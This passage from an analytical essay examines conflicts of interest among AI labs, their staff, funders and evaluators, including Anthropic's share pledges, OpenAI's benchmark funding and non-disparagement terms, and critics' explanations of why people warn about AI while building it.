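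Advisers who were paid more when the guesser's estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. The guessers' own estimates in these three cases averaged about $14, $17 and $18. Guessers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left the people it was meant to protect worse off.

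Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. The adviser may also feel freer to mislead after disclosing the conflict.

### How far this carries over to AI

We can't infer much about AI labs from the size of these effects. Cain's advisers were strangers who would never meet the guessers again, whereas a lab has a reputation to protect and rivals eager to expose misleading claims. But disclosures in AI have the same basic defect, because readers can't tell from them how much to discount a person's claims. Someone who knows that Amodei owns billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic still doesn't know whether to discount his view of its safety by 5% or by half.

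The drug trials are a better comparison for AI labs, because a lab that tests its own model chooses the tests, how hard to push the model and when to stop. The lab probably has more room for bias than a drug company does, since doctors can count whether a heart drug prevents deaths, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to act against its developers.

People at the labs do have one motive for caution that drug executives lack, since a catastrophe would kill them as well. Suppose that an employee has $10 million in shares, and that a delay would reduce their value by 5% and the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay would cost the employee $500,000. US regulators value reductions in the risk of death at about $13 million for each life saved, and by that measure the reduction in the employee's own risk is worth about $13,000. The financial loss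 is nearly 40 times as large, although the same delay would save eight million lives in expectation. In a case like this, only concern for other people can outweigh the financial loss, because self-preservation is too weak a motive.

### Shares and pledges at Anthropic

Many of Anthropic's staff say this concern is why they want the money, since they plan to give much of it away. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates what the company has disclosed from what others have estimated. The largest sum outside the founders' pledges is in the Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company. About half of the employees have joined a donation programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. The totals for employees come from the news site TechCrunch, which didn't have access to individual pledges.

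| Money | What is known from the company | Value at $87.64 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares | $74 billion |
| Employees' pledges | About half of staff take part | About $21 billion (estimate) |
| Anthropic's match | Three for one, or one for one | About $49 billion (estimate) |
| Founders' pledges | 80% of about 1.69 billion shares | About $118 billion |

All of these values depend on the price, which is from November 23. The founders' pledges are the least certain. The prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates or recipients. If the founders fulfill them, they will still have about $28 billion at the listing price, an average of $4 billion each.

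Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without giving up control. A founder keeps a say in the controlling vote by holding on to just 2% of their Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

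Employees who give their money away are less likely to be motivated by greed, but they still have a conflict of interest. An early Anthropic employee can have donations of up to half of their shares matched three to one. If they own 100 shares and pledge 50, Anthropic adds 150, and charities they believe in eventually receive 200. The employee keeps 50, and all of these shares are worth more if Anthropic grows quickly. If they think a few thousand dollars can save a child's life, a decision that lowers the share price will seem to them to mean that more children die.

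The Public Benefit Fund extends this incentive to the company itself. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company's board may add another 2% of its shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but it owns the fund outright and will decide who benefits.

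In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) thinks utilitarians are especially prone to persuade themselves that what suits them also serves the general good. Stock mentions a former employee who was asked in a job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes without being sure whether the offer depended on it, and resigned before he received any shares. An interviewer might ask this to screen out people who only want to get rich, but the question would also favour applicants who see a high share price as a moral good.

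The other labs have versions of the same problem. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI received about 26% of the company in its 2025 reorganisation, so its ability to do good depends on the value of the business it is supposed to restrain. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Google's parent company. Most of the parent's profit comes from advertising, so a single decision about a model affects its share price less, but the staff's careers still depend on the models' success.

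### The groups that expect the money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to Pollard. The estimated $70 billion from Anthropic's employees and the company's match is nearly nine times that. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) predicts that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors, will steer much of the new wealth. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the organization may grow a lot, but he doesn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

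Some effective altruists fear that donations from Anthropic employees will weaken the groups that are supposed to watch the labs. This could happen without any donor threatening anyone, because thousands of employees would each give to work they found sensible, and few would want to shut down their own employer. Groups that test models or advise companies would grow, while groups that want to ban frontier development would stay small. One critic suggests testing this fear with two predictions, that money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years and that groups recommending binding limits will grow more slowly than the rest.

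Safety groups already relied heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna, but their fortune came from Facebook, and most of that money didn't lose value when AI slowed down. Pollard reports that they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. This removes the private gain, but the nonprofit's budget would still fall if Anthropic stopped.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) claims that effective altruists increasingly fund one another. This is hard to reconcile, as a description of all the movement's giving, with Coefficient's decision in July to raise its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly funds health programmes in poor countries, to $1 billion. The claim fits AI safety better, because donors, their advisers and the people they fund often come from the same circle.

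Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and this year it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Economists who take the research money may do excellent work, but they will have much the same conflict of interest as doctors testing a sponsor's drug.

### Spouses and former colleagues

When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. They married, and she joined OpenAI in 2018 and later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky continued to help run Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, until 2023. He disclosed in his writing that his wife owned significant equity in both companies. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

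Christiano's career connects even more of these organisations. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the research group that METR later split off from, and became one of the first trustees of the trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board. He then left for the US government's AI safety institute. The other four original trustees included Zach Robinson, who ran a leading effective altruist organisation, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell.

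Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". That rules out an important kind of conflict, but not friendship or a shared belief that Anthropic's success is good for the world. Such ties have an innocent explanation. In 2017 very few people had thought seriously about AI risk, and they mostly knew one another, so a funder had little choice but to work with friends. For the same reason, agreement among a funder, a trustee and a founder doesn't amount to three independent opinions.

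### OpenAI and the mathematics test

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

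Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the arrangement earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping back a separate set to check. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April, it scored about 10%. That score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, which had probably used much more computation, and the set of problems had changed.

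Outsiders could not have told an honest score from a dishonest one. The secrecy also harmed contributors who had no conflict of interest, because some might have refused to help a frontier lab measure its progress and never got the chance to decide.

### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a confidential, lifelong promise not to criticise the company. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he hadn't known about the provision, although his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

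That July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had also barred criticism, and it told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns. There is no sign that Anthropic threatened to take back vested shares, the harshest part of OpenAI's terms, but its ban on criticism still conflicted with its stated mission and remained until outsiders complained.

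Such terms distort the public record, and readers can't correct for this. If ten people leave a lab and only the two contented ones talk about it, outsiders get the impression that everyone was happy. Removing the terms doesn't fully solve the problem, because a former employee who still holds millions of dollars in shares has a reason to soften any criticism.

### Who pays the evaluators

Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside frontier labs to provide a second opinion free of commercial pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who would pay their salaries. He says he keeps seeing entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000. If evaluators with the same skills work in the same office for a fifth of that, they will eventually apply to Anthropic. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who are deeply invested in the company.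 Karpf compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it.

METR's account of itself partly answers this. It says it is funded by donations and has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It therefore has no evaluation fees to lose, unlike Andersen, which depended on fees from Enron. METR has also advertised research jobs at well over $200,000, so the pay gap is smaller than Karpf assumes, at least before counting shares.

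METR could still lose its access to AI companies' models. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. METR has been fairly open about such limits. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to approve the text. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's October review but didn't. METR's blunt conclusions are good evidence that it resists pressure, but an evaluator that wants access again has a reason to choose its words carefully, regardless of who pays its staff.

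| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own safety team | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| METR | Donors | The lab, by agreement | The lab |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Mostly the lab, by agreement | The lab or the government |
| US national bank examiners | Banks, through compulsory fees | The law | The government |

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and Karpf replies that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it. The comparison also shows that industry money isn't always the main problem, since banks pay for their own examiners but can't withhold payment when they dislike a report.

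Even regulators with legal power can be influenced by working closely with the people they oversee. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim reported in 2009 that examiners posted inside banks had tended to defer to the banks. One person he interviewed said they had seen this begin within three weeks.

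### Whether effective altruists can oppose the labs

Connor Williams argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. The shares, marriages and shared careers linking the movement to the companies give a good deal of support to his first complaint, which is about conflicts of interest, while his second is about values.

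Some people do act against their financial interest. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to speak. But refusing that much money is rare, and a movement can't count on it.

Another reply is that insiders know things that outsiders don't. METR could judge Anthropic's monitoring only because it saw nonpublic material. This is a strong argument for listening to people with ties to the labs, but it doesn't show that they should make the decisions.

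Warnings that go against the speaker's own interest may also be more credible. Courts apply a similar idea when they admit some second-hand statements on the grounds that people seldom invent things that damage themselves. Pirate Wires notes that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the White House this summer to slow their companies down, when many of them were about to become very rich. They risked little by signing, since a slowdown that applied to every company might not have hurt their own much. Asking their employer to stop alone would have taken more courage. Still, one of Carlsmith's readers suggested that inside a company, a colleague who says that a delay will hurt their own shares too may be more persuasive than one with nothing to lose. The general public tends to react the opposite way, because many people assume that any warning from a lab is marketing.

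The movement's recent behaviour counts against the broadest version of Williams's charge. Nolan found that prominent safety researchers openly broke with Anthropic in the months before the listing, when its staff were about to become some of the field's richest donors. Adler said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". But the staff's donations have barely begun, and it will be easier to judge how independent the field is once its salaries depend on them.

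### Recusal, divestment and public money

US law generally bars a federal official who owns more than $15,000 of a company's shares from taking part in a matter specific to that company. An Anthropic employee who decides whether a model is safe may own hundreds of times that amount in Anthropic shares.

Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest leaves the decision to somebody else, works only when somebody without a conflict is available. A grant-maker married to a lab's founder can leave the decision to a colleague, but at a company where nearly everyone owns shares, there is no disinterested colleague to take over.

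Labs could instead give the people who judge safety the full value of their shares in cash. Carlsmith warns that if only those people were expected to give up their shares, safety jobs would pay much less than work on capabilities and attract fewer good researchers. Paying the full value in cash would avoid this, and it is hard to see a good argument against doing so for the few who sign off on releases. Carlsmith kept his own equity partly to donate and partly for his family and his freedom to change jobs, and said he might give it up later. His candour helps readers, but by his own account he still has a conflict of interest.

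Refusing equity does not remove every conflict of interest, because power and the wish to be first can bias a person as much as money does. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, yet the company raced as hard as any other AI developer.

A blind trust, whose manager invests without telling the owner how, does little to remove a conflict of interest if the owner puts in Anthropic shares and knows they are probably still there. The manager has to sell them and buy something else. Henry Paulson sold about $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares when he became US Treasury secretary in 2006, and the law let him defer the tax. Donors could similarly sell their shares first and then give charities cash in irrevocable grants that run for several years. A safety group that already has five years' funding can call for Anthropic to stop without cutting its own budget.

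Public funding removes the dependence on lab wealth, but governments have interests of their own. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute and gave it a mission closer to promoting American industry. A fund that all labs must pay into, run by a body that assigns the evaluators, would not depend on donors or yearly government budgets.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory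 that was breaking the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, and smoke from a chimney is much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model is hiding something.

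## How critics explain warning about AI while building it

Money can bias people who sincerely fear AI, but some critics doubt that the fear is sincere, and others think its sincerity hardly matters. Critics offer four explanations for why people warn about AI and build it anyway. The warnings may be advertising, or an attempt to get rules that keep out competitors. Builders and doomsayers may share one ideology, or people who really fear AI may build it because of commercial pressure. The explanation can vary from person to person, and more than one can apply to the same person.

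### Advertising and distraction

Anyone who warns that a product might be clever enough to wipe out humanity also implies that it is clever enough to do useful work, such as accounting. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's grandest claims about its product but presents them as dangers instead of benefits. Vinsel was mostly criticizing academics and journalists, but the idea applies equally to the labs' own warnings.

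Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), worries more that such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already causes. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

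In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press looked at what the companies gain by warning about AI. Both companies needed capital before listing their shares, and both had political goals ahead of the US midterm elections. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and called for a pause, the companies used the attention to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that Silicon Valley is more comfortable talking about extinction than about surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental effects of data centres. She added that militaries already use AI to kill people.

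Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed 10,800 people in the US and Britain headlines about AI catastrophes, its present harms or its benefits. People who read about catastrophes became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about readers, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time for hearings, or donors, who have fixed budgets.

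If the warnings were advertising, we would expect people at the labs to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, described the reverse in a resignation post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives toned it down with the press to sound sensible. That is one person's testimony, but the private emails among OpenAI's founders support it. Fear also can't be an obviously good way to sell AI, since plenty of people sell AI without it. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

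Vinsel's complaint doesn't depend on anyone lying, though. A sincere warning can still make investors think a product is more powerful than it is.

### Rules that keep out competitors

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, which people now call regulatory capture. One reason is that obeying a rule can cost large and small companies about the same. Suppose a new law costs every AI developer $10 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $20 million a year.

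In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen applied the economist Bruce Yandle's comparison of Baptists and bootleggers to AI. Baptists in the American South supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers quietly supported the same bans because they sold more when the shops were shut. Andreessen thinks some people who warn about AI are sincere, like the Baptists, but others are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved companies from startups and free open-source models.

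David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. ABC News notes that he has also blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and Andreessen have invested in technology companies that might gain from lighter rules, so the suspicion they direct at Amodei also applies to them.

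A company may favour rules for selfish reasons even when its product really is dangerous, so a selfish motive doesn't show that it has exaggerated the danger. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, partly because limits on advertising would make it hard for them to win customers from Philip Morris's Marlboro brand. According to Longterm Wiki, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to this sort of capture.

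The labs' lobbying fits the charge of regulatory capture less well. California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted the small developers whom capture is supposed to hurt. OpenAI and Google opposed it anyway, and Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm both gave money to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI. Andreessen's side reasonably answers that many startups build on large models that companies such as Meta give away, and that SB 1047 might have stopped those releases. But that harm to startups would have been a side effect, and it doesn't show that the labs wanted the bill.

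If the companies' plan was regulatory capture, it has also gone badly so far. Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China. The companies may have the next government in mind, since Democratic governors have quickly shown that they take the warnings seriously.

Large companies can also benefit without any new law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) that the largest labs are building a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet. Investors and suppliers of computing power, such as Nvidia and Google, then prefer them to smaller rivals. A lab would gain this advantage whether or not its reputation for safety was honest.

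### Gebru and Torres on a shared ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that the people who fear superintelligence and the people who long for it belong to the same tradition. In a 2024 paper they named it TESCREAL, after seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind.
- Extropianism: an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism from California in the late 1980s.
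- Singularitarianism: machines will soon set off an abrupt transformation of the world, and people should help to bring it about well.
- Cosmism: in its modern form, people will merge with machines and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism: the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism: the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks, because so many people could live in it.

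Part of their argument is historical. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to breed a better population. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The links to AI are more direct. Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s and later co-founded DeepMind. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Goertzel looks forward to people who "spread to the stars and roam the universe".

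The other part explains how someone can fear advanced AI and still build it. Like some religions, the movements promise a utopia and threaten an apocalypse. As *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates the argument, the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". The paper adds that the humanity to be saved in these visions doesn't really include Black and other marginalised people.

In the 2024 Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres argues that no group has done more to start the AI race than the people who warn about it, and that without them there probably wouldn't be one. In Torres's account, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list in 2001 whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and Legg wrote for it. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Torres compares the people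 who warn about AI to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says that everyone will drown unless he becomes captain, and concludes that governments should stop asking them for advice.

Belief in destiny is easy to find in what the builders write. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays, including one from 2024 in which Altman describes how humanity learned to "melt sand" and ended up with machines that can create ever more capable AI. This account makes AI seem like a natural development and leaves out the investors and companies that decided to pay for it. Hao describes the same habit of mind in the two camps that both expect AGI, but does not trace its origins.

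### Objections to the TESCREAL label

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The people it groups together disagree about the most important question in AI, which is whether to develop frontier systems and how fast. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down frontier development, Amodei wants to pace it, and Andreessen wants it to go faster and thinks the first two belong to something like a cult. Andreessen has nevertheless called himself a "TESCREAList" in his online profile. Many effective altruists work mainly on malaria or factory farming and have never had much interest in colonising space.

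Gebru and Torres could answer that people who share an ideology can still oppose each other, just as Catholics and Protestants fought wars although both were Christian. That is partly fair. The belief that Yudkowsky, Amodei and Altman clearly share is that superintelligence is possible, may be near and would change everything. But this is a prediction, and we can't judge whether it's true by where it came from. Many people with no connection to these movements now think something similar because they have watched the models improve.

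Loose use of such labels also leads to plain mistakes. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* counts Hinton among the "cyberlibertarians" who warn about AI, but he left the United States for Canada in the 1980s partly because he didn't want military funding, and he now wants governments to regulate AI much more strictly. The paper argues more convincingly that stories of doom can serve to justify leaving AGI in the hands of a few people, which could happen whatever the politics of those telling them.

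The TESCREAL account is strongest in explaining why people put money and effort into AGI in the early years, before it looked profitable. The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI support this explanation. Torres's claim that there would be no race without these ideologies goes too far, since Google had the chips, the engineers and a working chatbot.

### Karpf on industry self-regulation

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. But he thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and his evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing.

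Amodei's September plan had three parts: outside evaluators in every frontier lab, common rules that labs in democratic countries would commit to, and coordination with China. Karpf says these could all be good ideas. He objects that each of them benefits Anthropic, which already uses the tests and audits that the whole industry would adopt, and that Anthropic can revise any of them when they get in its way. He concludes that the industry should not shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He points to Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

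The listing is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. If Amodei really believes that a careful company does the most good by leading the field, he should want the money that keeps it there. Anthropic's behavior when caution would mean losing its lead is better evidence, and its decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally supports Karpf.

Many people inside the labs agree with him about the pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Competition also determines which labs remain at the frontier. A lab that spent less on computing power to be careful would soon fall behind, so the labs that remain are those that gave in to the pressure, even if every founder started out equally cautious.

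Karpf's remedy would be difficult to carry out because Trump appoints the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission and has shown little interest in regulating AI. Representatives of OpenAI argue that independent auditors are needed because the government may not act. For now the choice may be between voluntary checks and almost none, but a company that lobbies against binding rules can hardly use their absence as an excuse.

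### Alexander's rebuttal

In October 2026 Scott Alexander responded to the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture. He argued that stories about corporate plots are clearly false, pointing first to experts who have no company to promote.

Alexander cites a 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. By his account, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority. He guesses the numbers would be higher now.

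The results from the year before were somewhat lower. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. On the wording that Alexander quotes, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A median of 5% means that at most half answered 10% or above. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Alexander's figure for 2024 therefore implies a sizeable but believable increase in researchers' worry within a year.

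Critics of these surveys worry about who answers them. When AI Impacts announced the results of its 2023 survey, a reader pointed out that only about 15% of the researchers invited had taken part. If 45% of those who answered gave a 10% chance or more, but only 20% of those who didn't answer would have, the true share would be about 24%. People who choose to take part in something about AI risk can be very unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50% before it started, though the event was two years after the survey and the question was slightly different.

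Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by paying participants and revealing little about the questions beforehand. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported complaints about the framing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a doomer's perspective.

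Alexander's claim that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as people at the companies is too strong. Amodei's estimate starts at 10%, twice the typical researcher's in 2023. Hinton is also not a perfect example of an unaffiliated expert, since he worked at Google for ten years before he left in 2023 to speak freely. But Alexander needs only the weaker claim that many people with nothing to sell take the danger seriously, and even the pessimistic reading of the surveys supports that. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

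He next argues that the leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei's 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky is the clearest case. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, but his doctoral thesis had already discussed the danger. Altman wrote about it early in 2015, only a few months before he proposed a lab to Musk. Torres collected several of these early warnings to accuse the builders of hypocrisy, but they are also good evidence that Alexander is right that the builders were sincere.

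That year, Altman told an audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was joking, but the remark combines fear and ambition in a way that fits Karpf's view very well.

Alexander also says that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Few industries advertise by telling customers that the product may kill them, and the labs' warnings have helped people who want to shut the labs down. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. But this is Alexander's weakest argument, because companies sometimes follow foolish strategies, and investors who read Anthropic's warnings still valued it at more than a trillion dollars.

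### What sincerity leaves unexplained

The early warnings refute the claim that executives made up the danger to sell software or win favourable laws. They don't refute Gebru and Torres, whose explanation requires the builders to be sincere, or Karpf, who says he believes Amodei. They also don't fully rule out regulatory capture, because someone who has feared AI since 2013 may still prefer the safety rule that suits his company, and may not notice why he prefers it.

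To tell the explanations apart, we have to look at cases where they lead us to expect different behaviour.

| Explanation | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More alarm in public than in private | Founders' private emails were just as alarmed, and Coxon says executives tone it down |
| Shutting out competitors | Labs support strict laws that burden small rivals | OpenAI and Google opposed a bill that exempted small developers, and Anthropic sought to weaken it |
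| Shared ideology | Believers build AGI before it pays, and other people mostly don't | Believers founded DeepMind and OpenAI, but Google and Baidu also built large models |
| Commercial pressure | Caution gives way when a rival gets ahead, whatever the leaders believe | Google hurried out a chatbot after ChatGPT, and all three labs made their precautions depend on their rivals |

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with nothing to sell, so commercial pressure can't explain its founding. The belief that AGI was coming and had to be in the right hands explains it much better. That belief explains less of what the labs have done since 2022. Google's executives had no theory that AI would end the world, and they gave way to competition as fast as anyone, so a company doesn't need such a belief to keep racing.

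### Where critics on the left and right agree

Gebru and Andreessen would disagree about almost any law, but they describe the safety movement in similar ways. Both compare it to a religion that awaits the end of the world. Both think its warnings help a few large companies gain power, and neither would let those companies' chief executives write the rules. Sacks and Karpf also agree that Anthropic's proposals favour Anthropic.

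The critics disagree about who should hold the power instead. Karpf wants regulators to enforce the law against AI companies, and Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks that people can properly test. Andreessen wants startups and open-source developers to be free to compete with the large labs, which would put powerful models in many more hands. That would help if the danger is a monopoly, but it could make things much worse if Hinton and Bengio are right about the danger. Showing that Amodei has mixed motives doesn't settle which view of the danger is correct.

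## Dividing responsibility among founders, staff, funders and forecasters

The people who built language models had a lot of help. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. They used Google's transformer, Nvidia's chips, a supercomputer from Microsoft, and text by millions of people who didn't know what it would be used for. Other people supplied money, forecasts and encouragement. More people become involved once a model is on sale. For example, Happe, Cito and Wachter point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) that responsibility for AI agents that break into computers spreads to the people who build tools around the model and the people who run them.

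### The problem of many hands

In what the political theorist Dennis Thompson calls the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects blaming only individuals, because that may punish people who couldn't have prevented the harm. It also rejects blaming only the organisation, because that treats everyone in it alike, whatever they did.

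Thompson thinks we should keep blaming individuals, and that many of their excuses are weak. One is that somebody else would have done it. Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with this "normal excuse" about his life's work. If the excuse cleared one person, it would clear the next for the same reason, and so on until nobody was responsible. So even if somebody else would have done the work, that doesn't settle who is to blame.

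Another excuse is "I had no choice". Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses what to do, even though he didn't choose the storm. Competition may similarly have left Anthropic unable to stop the AI race alone, but nobody forced it to ask California's legislators for weaker enforcement.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it wasn't deliberate or negligent. An executive can still be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the company rewarded speed. Amodei feared an arms race in 2017, and OpenAI's executives attended a presentation about one, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can use ignorance as an excuse for the race.

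Describing the harm precisely also makes it easier to assign responsibility. We can say who led the research on GPT-3, and a proper inquiry could find out who pushed for the release of ChatGPT and who at Google hurried out a rival, even though nobody can say who is responsible for language models in general. This history looks much more like what the philosophers Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of an outcome, than like a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for it.

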